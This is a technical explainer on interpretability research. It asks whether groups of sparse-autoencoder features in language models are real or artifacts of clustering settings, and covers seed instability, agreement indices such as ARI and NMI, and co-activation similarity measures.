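# Are higher-level groups of interpretability features real, or artifacts of clustering choices?

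## What feature groups are, and what it would mean for one to be real

A feature group is a set of features inside a neural network that a clustering procedure puts together, usually because they respond to the same texts or point in similar directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal computations produce its behavior, can split a language model's activity into thousands or millions of features, each of which responds to a recognizable pattern. They then cluster the features and label the clusters, sometimes with a topic ("code and mathematics") and sometimes with a function or behavior of the model. A clustering procedure returns groups for almost any input, and researchers choose its settings, so it is open to dispute whether a group reflects the model, the settings, or both.

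### Sparse autoencoders and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. The individual units that produce these numbers, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, which is the usual reason researchers look beyond them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the activations in a more legible form. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their SAE first computes a strength for each feature $i$ from the activations $x$:

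$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The SAE then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up one direction $d_i$ per feature, each weighted by its strength:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimizes the average of $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature activity, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each token from few features. $\lambda$ sets the balance. The largest SAE in the study had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it learns.

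Features have no names when training ends, so a person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a description. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and when Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature by both kinds of evidence. Its activation must predict the presence of a concept and also matter causally to it. Clustering studies mostly use "feature" more loosely, for any learned direction that responds to a recognizable pattern.

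### Why researchers group them

People group features partly because thousands of separate ones are hard to sift through. For that reason, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, drew a map of 16,384 features from one of Google's public SAEs, colored it by cluster and had a language model label the clusters.

The other part is feature splitting. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, one broad feature tends to split into several narrow ones. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their dictionary of one million features, two in the dictionary of four million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for question marks, periods and commas, and cites a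 measurement in which only a third of the features in a doubled dictionary represented new concepts. Even one dictionary can contain several near-duplicates. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists five features in a single layer that all broadly refer to coffee and have nearly identical descriptions. A researcher studying how the model handles coffee will want to group those five features.

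Splitting doesn't show that the model itself has eleven San Francisco features and no general one, because the dictionary's training objective can also cause it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that an optimal dictionary will not contain both a "dog" feature and a "labrador" feature that fires only when "dog" does, unless their directions coincide, because rearranging the pair would always improve the training objective. In the stable arrangements, the features are mutually exclusive. There is either one feature per breed or a "dog" feature that doesn't fire on labradors, which is called feature absorption. Splitting can also continue as the dictionary gets wider, and in very wide dictionaries the optimum can approach one feature per data point. The proof concerns an idealized dictionary that practical SAEs only approximate, but it means that some of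 the fragmentation that clustering repairs comes from the dictionary.

Features can belong together in more than one way. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines split features as narrow features whose firing hardly overlaps but adds up to that of a broad feature. It also defines a "feature family" as several units that tend to activate together. Both are reasonable kinds of group, but a procedure that looks for features firing on the same token will find feature families and miss split features.

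### The procedure in five steps

Most published feature groups come out of some version of the following procedure.

1. **Train a dictionary.** The researcher chooses the layer, the number of features, the sparsity penalty, the training text and the dictionary seed, which is the random start of the SAE's training. Even the seed matters, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that some features almost never reappear under a different one.
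2. **Measure similarity between features.** One option compares their directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Another counts co-activation, meaning that two features are active on the same token or text. The researcher picks the measure and, for co-activation, the length of text that counts as "the same".
3. **Build a graph.** Each feature becomes a node and each similarity a link. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, so most studies keep only the strongest links. The choice is where to cut.
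4. **Choose an objective and a resolution.** The objective scores a proposed division of the graph, typically by rewarding communities, sets of nodes more densely linked to each other than to the rest. Modularity is the best-known such score. A resolution parameter, written γ, sets how fine the groups are; other methods ask directly for a number of groups.
5. **Run an algorithm.** No computer can check every division. Six features already allow 203, and the count explodes from there. Algorithms such as Louvain and Leiden therefore search for a high-scoring division from a random start, the clustering seed, and the choice of algorithm and seed can affect where the search ends.

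Four studies carry out these steps in different ways. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether features that fire in the same documents also lie near each other in space, as related neurons do in a brain, and called their groups "lobes". *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) clustered the features of a driving model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, wanted to know, before any training on it, what a set of human preference data would teach a language model. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, grouped the model's own neurons instead of dictionary features, using how strongly each neuron influenced the predicted next token.

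| Study | Similarity | Links kept | Method and resolution | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Firing in the same 256-token block, five measures compared | All | Spectral clustering, number of groups set by hand | 2 or 3 in the main illustrations |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* | Correlation of on/off firing | Correlation of at least 0.35 | Connected components of three or more features | 4, with 64, 36, 34 and 27 features |
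| Bhalla and colleagues | Normalized mutual information of on/off firing | Top 1% of pairs | Leiden, groups under four dropped | 814 |
| Shilov and colleagues | How far joint influence on a prompt exceeds its expected frequency | At least 5 shared prompts and a z-score of 8 | Leiden at six resolutions, results pooled | Thousands |

The driving study grouped nodes into connected components, which are sets of nodes that can be reached from one another along links. Its cutoff of 0.35 therefore determines both which nodes are linked and how finely they are grouped. Raising the cutoff can only split or shrink components, and lowering it can only merge or enlarge them. The four groups corresponded to turning left, turning right, driving straight slowly and driving straight fast, even though the clustering used neither route nor speed. This is evidence that the groups captured something about driving,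 but it doesn't show that 0.35 is the right cutoff.

### Comparing two partitions

Steps four and five usually produce a partition, which divides all the features into groups that do not overlap. Shilov and colleagues pool several partitions, so their final groups can overlap. To test whether a choice mattered, a researcher changes it and measures how well the new partition agrees with the original.

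The adjusted Rand index (ARI) does this by looking at pairs. Let $S$ be the number of pairs of features that both partitions put together, $A$ the number that the first puts together, $B$ the number that the second puts together, and $N$ the number of all possible pairs. Two random partitions with the same group sizes would share $E = AB/N$ pairs on average. The index is the agreement beyond that, as a fraction of the most there could be:

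$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - E}$$

It equals 1 for identical partitions and is about 0 when they agree no better than chance.

Suppose one run divides six features into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and another into {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}, so that only feature 3 has moved. The first run groups 3 + 3 = 6 pairs together, and the second groups 1 + 6 = 7. They share 4 of the 15 possible pairs: 1–2, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6. Random groupings of the same sizes would share 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs on average, so the index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32, where 6.5 is the average of 6 and 7. A cruder count that also credits the pairs both runs keep apart would give a much higher figure, with agreement on 10 of 15 pairs, or 67%.

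Normalized mutual information (NMI) instead measures how much knowing a feature's group in one partition reduces the uncertainty about its group in the other. This reduction is divided by the average uncertainty of the two partitions, which gives a score between 0 and 1. For the six features it is 0.48. NMI doesn't correct for chance, and it gives inflated scores to partitions with many small groups. If we compare {1,2,3},{4,5,6} with a partition that puts every feature in its own group, NMI rises to 0.56, while the ARI is 0. Li and colleagues used adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance. A reported agreement of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which index was used.

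### Four meanings of "real"

People mean different things when they call a feature group real. They may mean that it is stable, so that it reappears across runs when someone changes a choice that shouldn't matter, such as the seed. They may mean that it exceeds chance, so that it is stronger than what the same procedure finds in a null model (randomized data that keep simple properties of the original but lack the structure in question). They may mean that it is causal, so that acting on the group, for instance by ablating it (switching it off), changes the model's behavior as the label predicts. Or they may mean that it is useful for some purpose. It is easy to show that a group is real in one of these senses and then write as if it were real in another.

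A clustering can be stable even when the data contain no separate groups. For example, k-means, an algorithm that divides points among a fixed number of centers, can be set to find two groups in a single elongated cloud of points with no gap. It will cut the cloud across the middle, in nearly the same place with a new seed or a fresh sample. A group can also be stable under some choices but not others. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) compared features by the tokens that occur around their activations and found families of punctuation, scripts and code-like templates. The assignments were stable across random seeds and graph settings, but clustering the same features by the cosine similarity of their directions did not recover the families.

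Conversely, features can have strong structure but no stable partition. Suppose there are twelve features, one per month, and each tends to fire with its neighbors in the calendar. The links would be stronger than in any shuffled version of the data. But a division into four groups of three could start equally well in January, February or March, and two such divisions have an ARI of only 0.19. A similar limit applies to the findings of Li and colleagues. Their lobes matched the spatial arrangement of the features far better than randomized versions did, by 954 and 74 standard deviations in two tests, and they concluded that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke". The tests rule out the possibility that co-activation is unrelated to geometry, but they don't show whether the features form two lobes or three.

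Shilov and colleagues give the clearest causal evidence. One of their groups consists of six neurons in six layers that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing these neurons substantially changed the model's predictions on most such prompts, while removing six random neurons barely changed them. But the method pools six resolutions because each one misses groups that others find, so a group can have a causal effect and still disappear when the resolution changes. A causal test can also be too easy to pass, because if one feature drives a behavior, a set made of that feature and a few inert ones will drive it too.

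Usefulness is the least demanding standard for a feature group. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to sort features into "4-8 thematic clusters" that a monitor could use, for example to tell early from late training. The prompt sets the number of groups. If the monitor works, the groups meet this standard, even if another run would have grouped the features differently.

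### Does the right grouping depend on the aim?

In *What are the true clusters?*, the statistician Hennig (2015) argues that asking for the true clusters is an incomplete request. Hennig lists thirteen properties that people want from clusters, including small distances within a group, dense connected regions, good representation by a central member, stability and a low number of groups. Some of these conflict. For example, a dense connected region can be long and thin, with its ends far apart, so a method that requires small distances within a group has to split it. Which property matters most depends on what the clusters are for. Someone who wants to show one picture per group from an image database needs a good central member. A biologist delimiting species does not, because members of one species may differ widely in size and live far apart.

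Collecting more data wouldn't resolve this either. Hennig constructs a distribution from five overlapping bell-shaped components. It has four peaks and, at a suitable cutoff, three regions of high density, while the best division around five centers differs from the five components. Each answer is correct under some definition of a cluster, so even someone who knew the distribution exactly would still have to choose a definition.

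Hennig separates "constructive" aims, where people divide data for convenience whether or not there are real differences, from "realist" aims, where they hope to discover real differences. Market segmentation can be purely constructive. Realist aims also require decisions. Male and female are real categories, but data from an attitude survey may not reveal them. The social classes one finds depend on whether one measures ownership, occupation, education or social contact. Grouping features requires decisions too. Someone who wants a readable map needs compact groups with a clear theme, while someone who wants to switch off a behavior needs every feature that drives it, however dissimilar those features look.

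A realist can accept all of this and reply that our aims determine which question we ask but not its answer. Natural kinds, in philosophy, are divisions that exist regardless of anyone's interests, and the standard candidates are chemical elements and biological species. Hennig doubts that "natural" is a helpful word and points out that even these examples are contested, but grants that some categorizations seem impossible to escape once we meet what the philosopher Hasok Chang calls reality outside our control. The realist's reply is stronger for neural networks than for surveys because researchers can intervene on a network. For example, whether removing six neurons breaks the model's handling of "an" doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

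However, the reply does not guarantee a unique answer. Barez and colleagues treat it as an open question whether researchers should expect one mechanistic description of a behavior or several valid ones. They describe how three teams carefully reverse-engineered small networks trained on algebraic group operations. The first team explained the learned algorithm, the second argued that this explanation was incomplete, and the third found both accounts incomplete.

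Hennig is right that the question "is this group real?" has no answer until someone says what the group is supposed to be. But this doesn't make every group real, because a group can fail to meet its stated aim. To call a group "behavior-level" is to make the demanding claim that the model uses these features together to produce the behavior. Neither a stable partition nor a convenient label establishes that.

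## The features themselves change from one training run to the next

Every feature group is a list of features from one dictionary. If researchers retrain that dictionary on the same model and text, changing only the dictionary's random seed, many of the listed features don't reappear. Barez and colleagues count this among the known failure modes of SAEs. This instability affects groups before clustering starts, because an algorithm can only group the features that the dictionary contains.

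### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. An SAE's features have no natural order, so the researchers first had to pair up features across SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions (the $w_i$ in the SAE's formulas) and once on the decoder directions (the $d_i$). They counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

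By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When the researchers compared nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features seem interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could correctly identify, about 87% of the time, where it fired. Its assigned partner in the second dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that nobody should read its dictionary as the list of features the model uses.

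The share of features that recur across seeds depends heavily on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common between seeds, but they used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, which are trained with a penalty on feature activity. The lower figures come from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU SAEs when they compared the two types directly.

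When some features don't recur in a second training run, a group loses a larger share of its pairs than of its features. Suppose that each feature has a 30% chance of recurring, independently of the others. A group of ten will keep three features on average. But grouping features means claiming that they belong together, and a pair can only stay together if both features recur. That happens for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of pairs, or 18% if each feature has a 42% chance of recurring. Even a perfect clustering algorithm couldn't recover the other pairs, because the second dictionary lacks at least one feature from each.

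### Stable and unstable features

Real features don't all have the same chance of recurring, and Gerasimov and colleagues measured it for each one separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active on any token. All the runs used the same data in the same order. For a feature with decoder direction $d_i$ in one dictionary, the reappearance rate is the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a feature pointing in nearly the same direction:

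$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

They called a feature stable if this rate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. Roughly half the features were stable and 8 to 10% were unstable. The mean rate was about 0.75, far above the 42% for Pythia, but the models, layers and dictionary sizes differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test to pass.

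Many of the unstable features concern spelling. A language model described a typical one as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", while a typical stable feature responds to "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly distinguished stable from unstable features in 88 of 100 cases. Unstable features also fire less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features.

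If features recur independently, a group of ten stable features should keep at least 90% of its pairs from one training run to the next, while a group of ten unstable features should keep almost none. Two groups from the same dictionary can therefore depend on the seed to very different degrees, and the average for the whole dictionary is a poor guide to either.

Unstable features also contribute less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction, then measured how much worse the reconstruction became and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token from it. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often. Removing the stable features still worsened both measures far more. This is reassuring for someone who wants to account for most of what a model does on ordinary text, but less so for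 a group that stands for a rare behavior, because features that almost never fire have little effect on an average over ordinary text.

Unstable features don't recur individually, but they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, the unstable features filled 59 to 65% of the space, and equally large sets of stable features filled about 80%. These figures use effective rank, which counts dimensions according to how evenly the features' directions spread over them. The main dimensions that Gerasimov and colleagues extracted from one seed's unstable features also accurately approximated the region that other seeds' unstable features filled.

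The feature directions can change between runs while the region they cover stays the same. Suppose one dictionary has three features in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has three in the same plane, at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each feature is 60° from its nearest neighbors in the other dictionary, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5, too low to count as a match. Yet both sets span the same plane, and each feature in the second dictionary is the sum of two from the first. For example, the unit vectors at 0° and 120° add up to the unit vector at 60°.

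Gerasimov and colleagues tested on artificial data whether SAE training can produce this situation. They built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 80 of which pointed in general directions while 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries agreed on the region these features occupied clearly more than chance would predict. The experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, but as the researchers point out, it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way. A related proposal is that some concepts occupy curved surfaces, or manifolds, which SAEs can divide in several equally valid ways.

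They also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Most of the stability disappeared, so the reappearance rate does reflect something about the trained model. The automatic descriptions could still score highly on the random model. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that another run would produce the same feature or group.

Longer training reduces instability only up to a point. As Gerasimov and colleagues raised the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of features fell and then leveled off at about 8%. ReLU SAEs had fewer than 1% unstable features, but at a similar level of sparsity they captured 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. The researchers also pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly retrained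 the combined dictionary. It had far fewer unstable features and nearly the usual reconstruction quality. Someone who plans to cluster features could start from such a dictionary, but building it requires several training runs and loses some of the rarer features.

### Dictionary size and training data

A group also depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE features are not "canonical units", meaning the natural pieces into which everyone should divide a model. Their evidence was that features change with dictionary size and that a second SAE, trained on the features of the first, can break them into more specific ones, according to summaries by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues.

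Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less between seeds. The pattern in the other study is more mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues report the following shares of unstable features:

| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
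| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The other rows don't predict the Pythia figure for the largest dictionary. To find out how stable a particular dictionary is, a researcher has to train a second one and compare their features.

The best case for stable features comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features and prove that, under certain conditions, even a dictionary too small to hold them all will recover the most common ones. Larger dictionaries should then keep those and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match, again at a cosine of 0.7, in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained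 on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

These results can be reconciled because a core of common features can persist while two large dictionaries disagree about much of the rest. Seventy percent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, or 2% of the largest dictionary. Peng and colleagues found that more prevalent features were more likely to persist, which fits the low firing rates of unstable features in GPT-2. But Paulo and Belrose also found frequently firing features without a counterpart. Still, groups built from common features should be more likely to reappear in other dictionaries than groups built from rare ones.

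The amount of training data also matters, though the usual quality scores may not show its effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference in reconstruction quality, but only 2% of its features had a strict match in the reference. At 50 million tokens, the share was 29%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well and still contain features, and so groups, that more training would replace. Song and colleagues argue that consistency between runs should be a primary target when researchers evaluate SAEs.

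### Comparing groups from different dictionaries

The adjusted Rand index compares two partitions of the same items. Two dictionaries contain different features, so a researcher who has clustered both has to link the features of one to those of the other before computing the index.

The obvious way to link the dictionaries is to match their features one to one, drop those without a partner and compute the index on the rest. If the dictionaries share 30% of their features, the result describes only that 30%, which will tend to be the most reproducible part. The index can therefore greatly overstate how stable the clustering is. Matching can also miss related features. In the plane example, it would find no pairs, although the two sets of features are closely related.

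Matching can also pair features that behave differently. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models by ablating a feature, separately ablating its match from another seed, and comparing the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the original feature. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. In the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. One reason is that two features can add the same direction while firing on different parts of an image. The experiment did not involve language models, but it suggests that cosines above 0.7 may not be enough to show that two features are the same.

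Optimal transport allows a feature to have several partial counterparts. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give each feature a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. They then compute the cheapest way to move all the weight of one dictionary onto the other, where moving weight between dissimilar features costs more, with a small extra term that spreads the weight out. If $P_{jk}$ is the weight that moves from feature $j$ to feature $k$, and $a_j$ is the weight of feature $j$, the share of group $I$ that ends up in group $J$ is

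$$\theta_{I,J} = \frac{\sum_{j \in I,\, k \in J} P_{jk}}{\sum_{j \in I} a_j}$$

This applies directly to groups, and the match between two features need not be symmetric. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two features from different seeds both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's weight, a difference that one-to-one matching would have hidden.

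The method must send all of a group's weight somewhere, so even a group with no real counterpart gets a match, and only the high transport cost reveals the problem. A large target group also receives more weight because of its size. If $J$ holds 40% of the second dictionary's weight, a plan that ignored similarity would send 40% of any group's weight there, so a share of 0.4 is no evidence of a match. The transported shares also depend on the texts. Suvorikova and colleagues found significant differences between stories about animals and stories about families in 91 of 120 tests. Weighting by activation gives rare features little influence, although they can account for much of the disagreement. In larger models, the weakest features held 10% of the total weight but produced 28 to 40% of the transport cost.

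Sparse maps rewrite each feature as a weighted sum of a few features from the other dictionary. In the plane, such a map would recover every feature exactly. A second paper by Li (2026), *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, used sparse maps to carry attribution graphs from one seed to another. An attribution graph records how much a small change in each feature at one layer would change each feature at the next. Li trained SAEs on two neighboring layers of Pythia-70M and translated the graph of one seed into the features of another. On a scale where 1 is a perfect translation and 0 is no better than an empty graph, sparse maps scored 0.57 and one-to-one matching scored 0.22. Only a fifth of the decoder directions needed just one counterpart, so most of the translation relied on combinations of features.

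Li's maps also beat random maps of the same sparsity, which matters because some combination of thousands of features will always fit a little. A harder problem is that the maps translate directions, while which features fire depends on a cutoff. When Li looked only at features active in the first dictionary, the score was 0.85 if the map could use every feature of the second dictionary, but 0.47 if it could use only those active there too. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss. A group can therefore seem to be missing from another run because the matching features fell just short of the cutoff.

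Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by the unstable features, which tests whether two groups fill the same dimensions, regardless of their individual directions. This works for the plane, but it can't distinguish two different groups that lie in the same plane. It also becomes uninformative as groups grow, because almost any two groups of several thousand features will fill nearly all of GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

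A more practical option is to compare the groups' activations on the same text, which doesn't require each feature to have a counterpart in the other dictionary. The researcher can run both dictionaries on the same tokens, sum each group's activations on each token, and correlate the sums across dictionaries. Alternatively, the researcher can assign each token to the group with the highest sum in each dictionary. This gives two partitions of the same tokens, so the adjusted Rand index is usable again.

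This kind of agreement shows only that the groups fire at the same times on the sampled texts. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can fire in perfect proportion yet point in unrelated directions, or point in the same direction yet never fire together. Two groups might therefore respond to the same legal documents while one represents their vocabulary and the other their formatting, a difference that only an intervention would reveal.

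Small changes in wording can also alter which features fire. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, kept the dictionary fixed and recorded the features active on a noun in a simple sentence such as "This is a shovel," then put one to five adjectives before the noun. Typically, 20 to 60% of the original features switched off, even though, as they write, "A shovel should not become less of a shovel because it is yellow." In the main model they examined, about 80% of the lost features that had been active at an earlier layer were close to zero at the noun, which suggests that they had faded out rather than been actively suppressed. This change is between inputs, not training runs, but it makes a list of active features an unreliable way to identify a group. Adding up activation strengths is safer than counting active features, because features near their threshold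 then count for less.

### Are groups steadier than their members?

Groups of features might recur across training runs even when individual features don't. For example, if one dictionary has features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" and another has "weekday" and "weekend", no single feature recurs, but both could contain a group about days of the week. More generally, if runs with different seeds differ only in how they divide the same region into features, a group that covers the region should appear in every run.

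The reproducible subspaces in GPT-2 support this idea, but on too large a scale. Each comes from all the unstable features in a dictionary, well over a thousand of them, which together fill about 450 to 500 dimensions. This doesn't show that a group of ten or fifty features would keep its own smaller region. Li's sparse maps work at a finer scale because they express each feature as a combination of a few others. But they map each feature separately, so the features of one group need not map onto features that a clustering algorithm would also group together.

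But Li's vision experiment suggests that a second dictionary does not merely spread a missing feature over several of its own. If it did, ablating those features together should have the same effect as ablating the original. Li tried this with up to eight features chosen one at a time, and with a weighted sum over all the features of the second dictionary. The weighted sum did best, but in the three settings it raised the number of successes out of 2,560 only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104, and from 1,790 to 1,852. It almost never worked for features whose best match was weak.

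Li's two results can both be right because the tests measure different things. In the plane, the feature at 60° is the sum of those at 0° and 120°, but the pair can replace it only if both fire equally strongly whenever it fires, which the geometry doesn't guarantee. The ablation test is more relevant for a group meant to represent a behavior. However, it needs to be repeated on language models before its result is applied to them, because the vision SAEs learned from only 4,000 images.

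None of these experiments clustered several dictionaries separately and checked whether the same groups came back, so it is plausible that groups are more stable than individual features, but this has not been measured directly. A direct test would have to control for group size, because a single group containing every feature recurs in every run, and two large random groups fire on many of the same texts. It should therefore compare the groups with random groups of the same size and firing rate. It would also need to cluster each dictionary several times with different clustering seeds, because otherwise a group could disappear due to the clustering rather than the dictionary.

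## How similarity between features is measured

A clustering algorithm works only with the similarity graph it is given, so the measure used to build that graph determines what it means for two features to belong together. If similarity means firing in the same documents, features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are closely related, since calendars and schedules mention both. If it means firing on the same token, they are unrelated or even opposites. Later steps in the procedure can't show which measure was the right one.

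### Directions and counts

The simplest measure compares the directions that two features add to the reconstruction:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity between feature directions can be computed from the dictionary alone, without any text. Some researchers skip the graph and run a density-based algorithm such as HDBSCAN on the directions themselves. HDBSCAN groups points in dense regions and leaves the points between them ungrouped. It still relies on cosine similarity, because the squared distance between two directions of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

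Co-activation measures start from counts. Suppose that, among 10,000 texts, a "contract" feature fires in 200, a "court" feature in 200, and a comma feature in 9,000. The contract feature fires with the court feature in 100 texts and with the comma feature in 180.

| Measure | Contract and court | Contract and comma |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in which both fire | 100 | 180 |
| Number expected by chance | 4 | 180 |
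| Conditional co-activation | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Simple matching coefficient | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Normalized mutual information | 0.29 | 0 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.49 | 0 |
| z-score | 49 | 0 |

Conditional co-activation is the share of texts activating the contract feature that also activate the other feature. The comma feature looks more similar to the contract feature by both this measure and the raw count, but it would look similar to almost any feature because it fires in 90% of all texts. In a graph built this way, a few very common features link to everything and can merge unrelated groups.

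The simple matching coefficient has the opposite flaw. It is the share of texts in which two features agree, including those where neither fires, so two unrelated features that each fire in 200 texts would score 0.96. Jaccard similarity divides the number of texts in which both features fire by the number in which at least one does. This penalizes the comma feature, but the score for two unrelated features still depends on how common they are.

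The phi coefficient subtracts what chance predicts. If $n$ is the number of texts, $n_i$ and $n_j$ the numbers in which each feature fires, and $n_{ij}$ the number in which both do, then

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{n\,n_{ij} - n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i n_j (n-n_i)(n-n_j)}}$$

The phi coefficient ($\phi$) is zero when two features occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. A z-score also corrects for chance, but it divides the surplus of joint occurrences by the standard deviation of that surplus under random shuffling, which gives $z = \phi\sqrt{n-1}$ for $n$ texts. For a given positive phi, z therefore grows with the number of texts. A cutoff of z = 8 corresponds to a phi of 0.08 with 10,000 texts and 0.008 with a million, so a fixed z cutoff admits weaker links as the corpus grows.

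Normalized mutual information, the measure in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, applies the index for comparing partitions to two on/off patterns:

$$\text{NMI}_{ij} = \frac{2\,I(i;j)}{H(i)+H(j)}$$

The entropy $H(i)$ is the uncertainty about whether feature $i$ fires, and the mutual information $I(i;j)$ is how much that uncertainty falls once we know whether feature $j$ fires. Mutual information is zero when the two features fire independently, but it doesn't distinguish features that fire together more often than chance from those that do so less often.

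Chance-corrected measures such as phi can give related features a low score when one is much broader than the other. Suppose a "dog" feature fires in 1,000 of 10,000 texts and a "labrador" feature fires in 100 of those 1,000. The labrador feature never fires without the dog feature, but phi is only 0.30, the maximum for two features with these frequencies. A cutoff of 0.35 would remove the link between them.

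Conditional co-activation gives this pair a perfect score, at least from labrador to dog. O'Neill, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this measure to find "feature families", each a broad parent feature with several narrower children. They trained SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts in astronomy and machine learning. For each pair of features, they divided how often both fired by how often one of them fired. They dropped links below 0.1 and kept the strongest links that formed a tree. Children typically fired with their parent 7 to 12 times as often as with one another in the astronomy SAEs, but only 1.2 to 3.5 times as often in the machine-learning SAEs.

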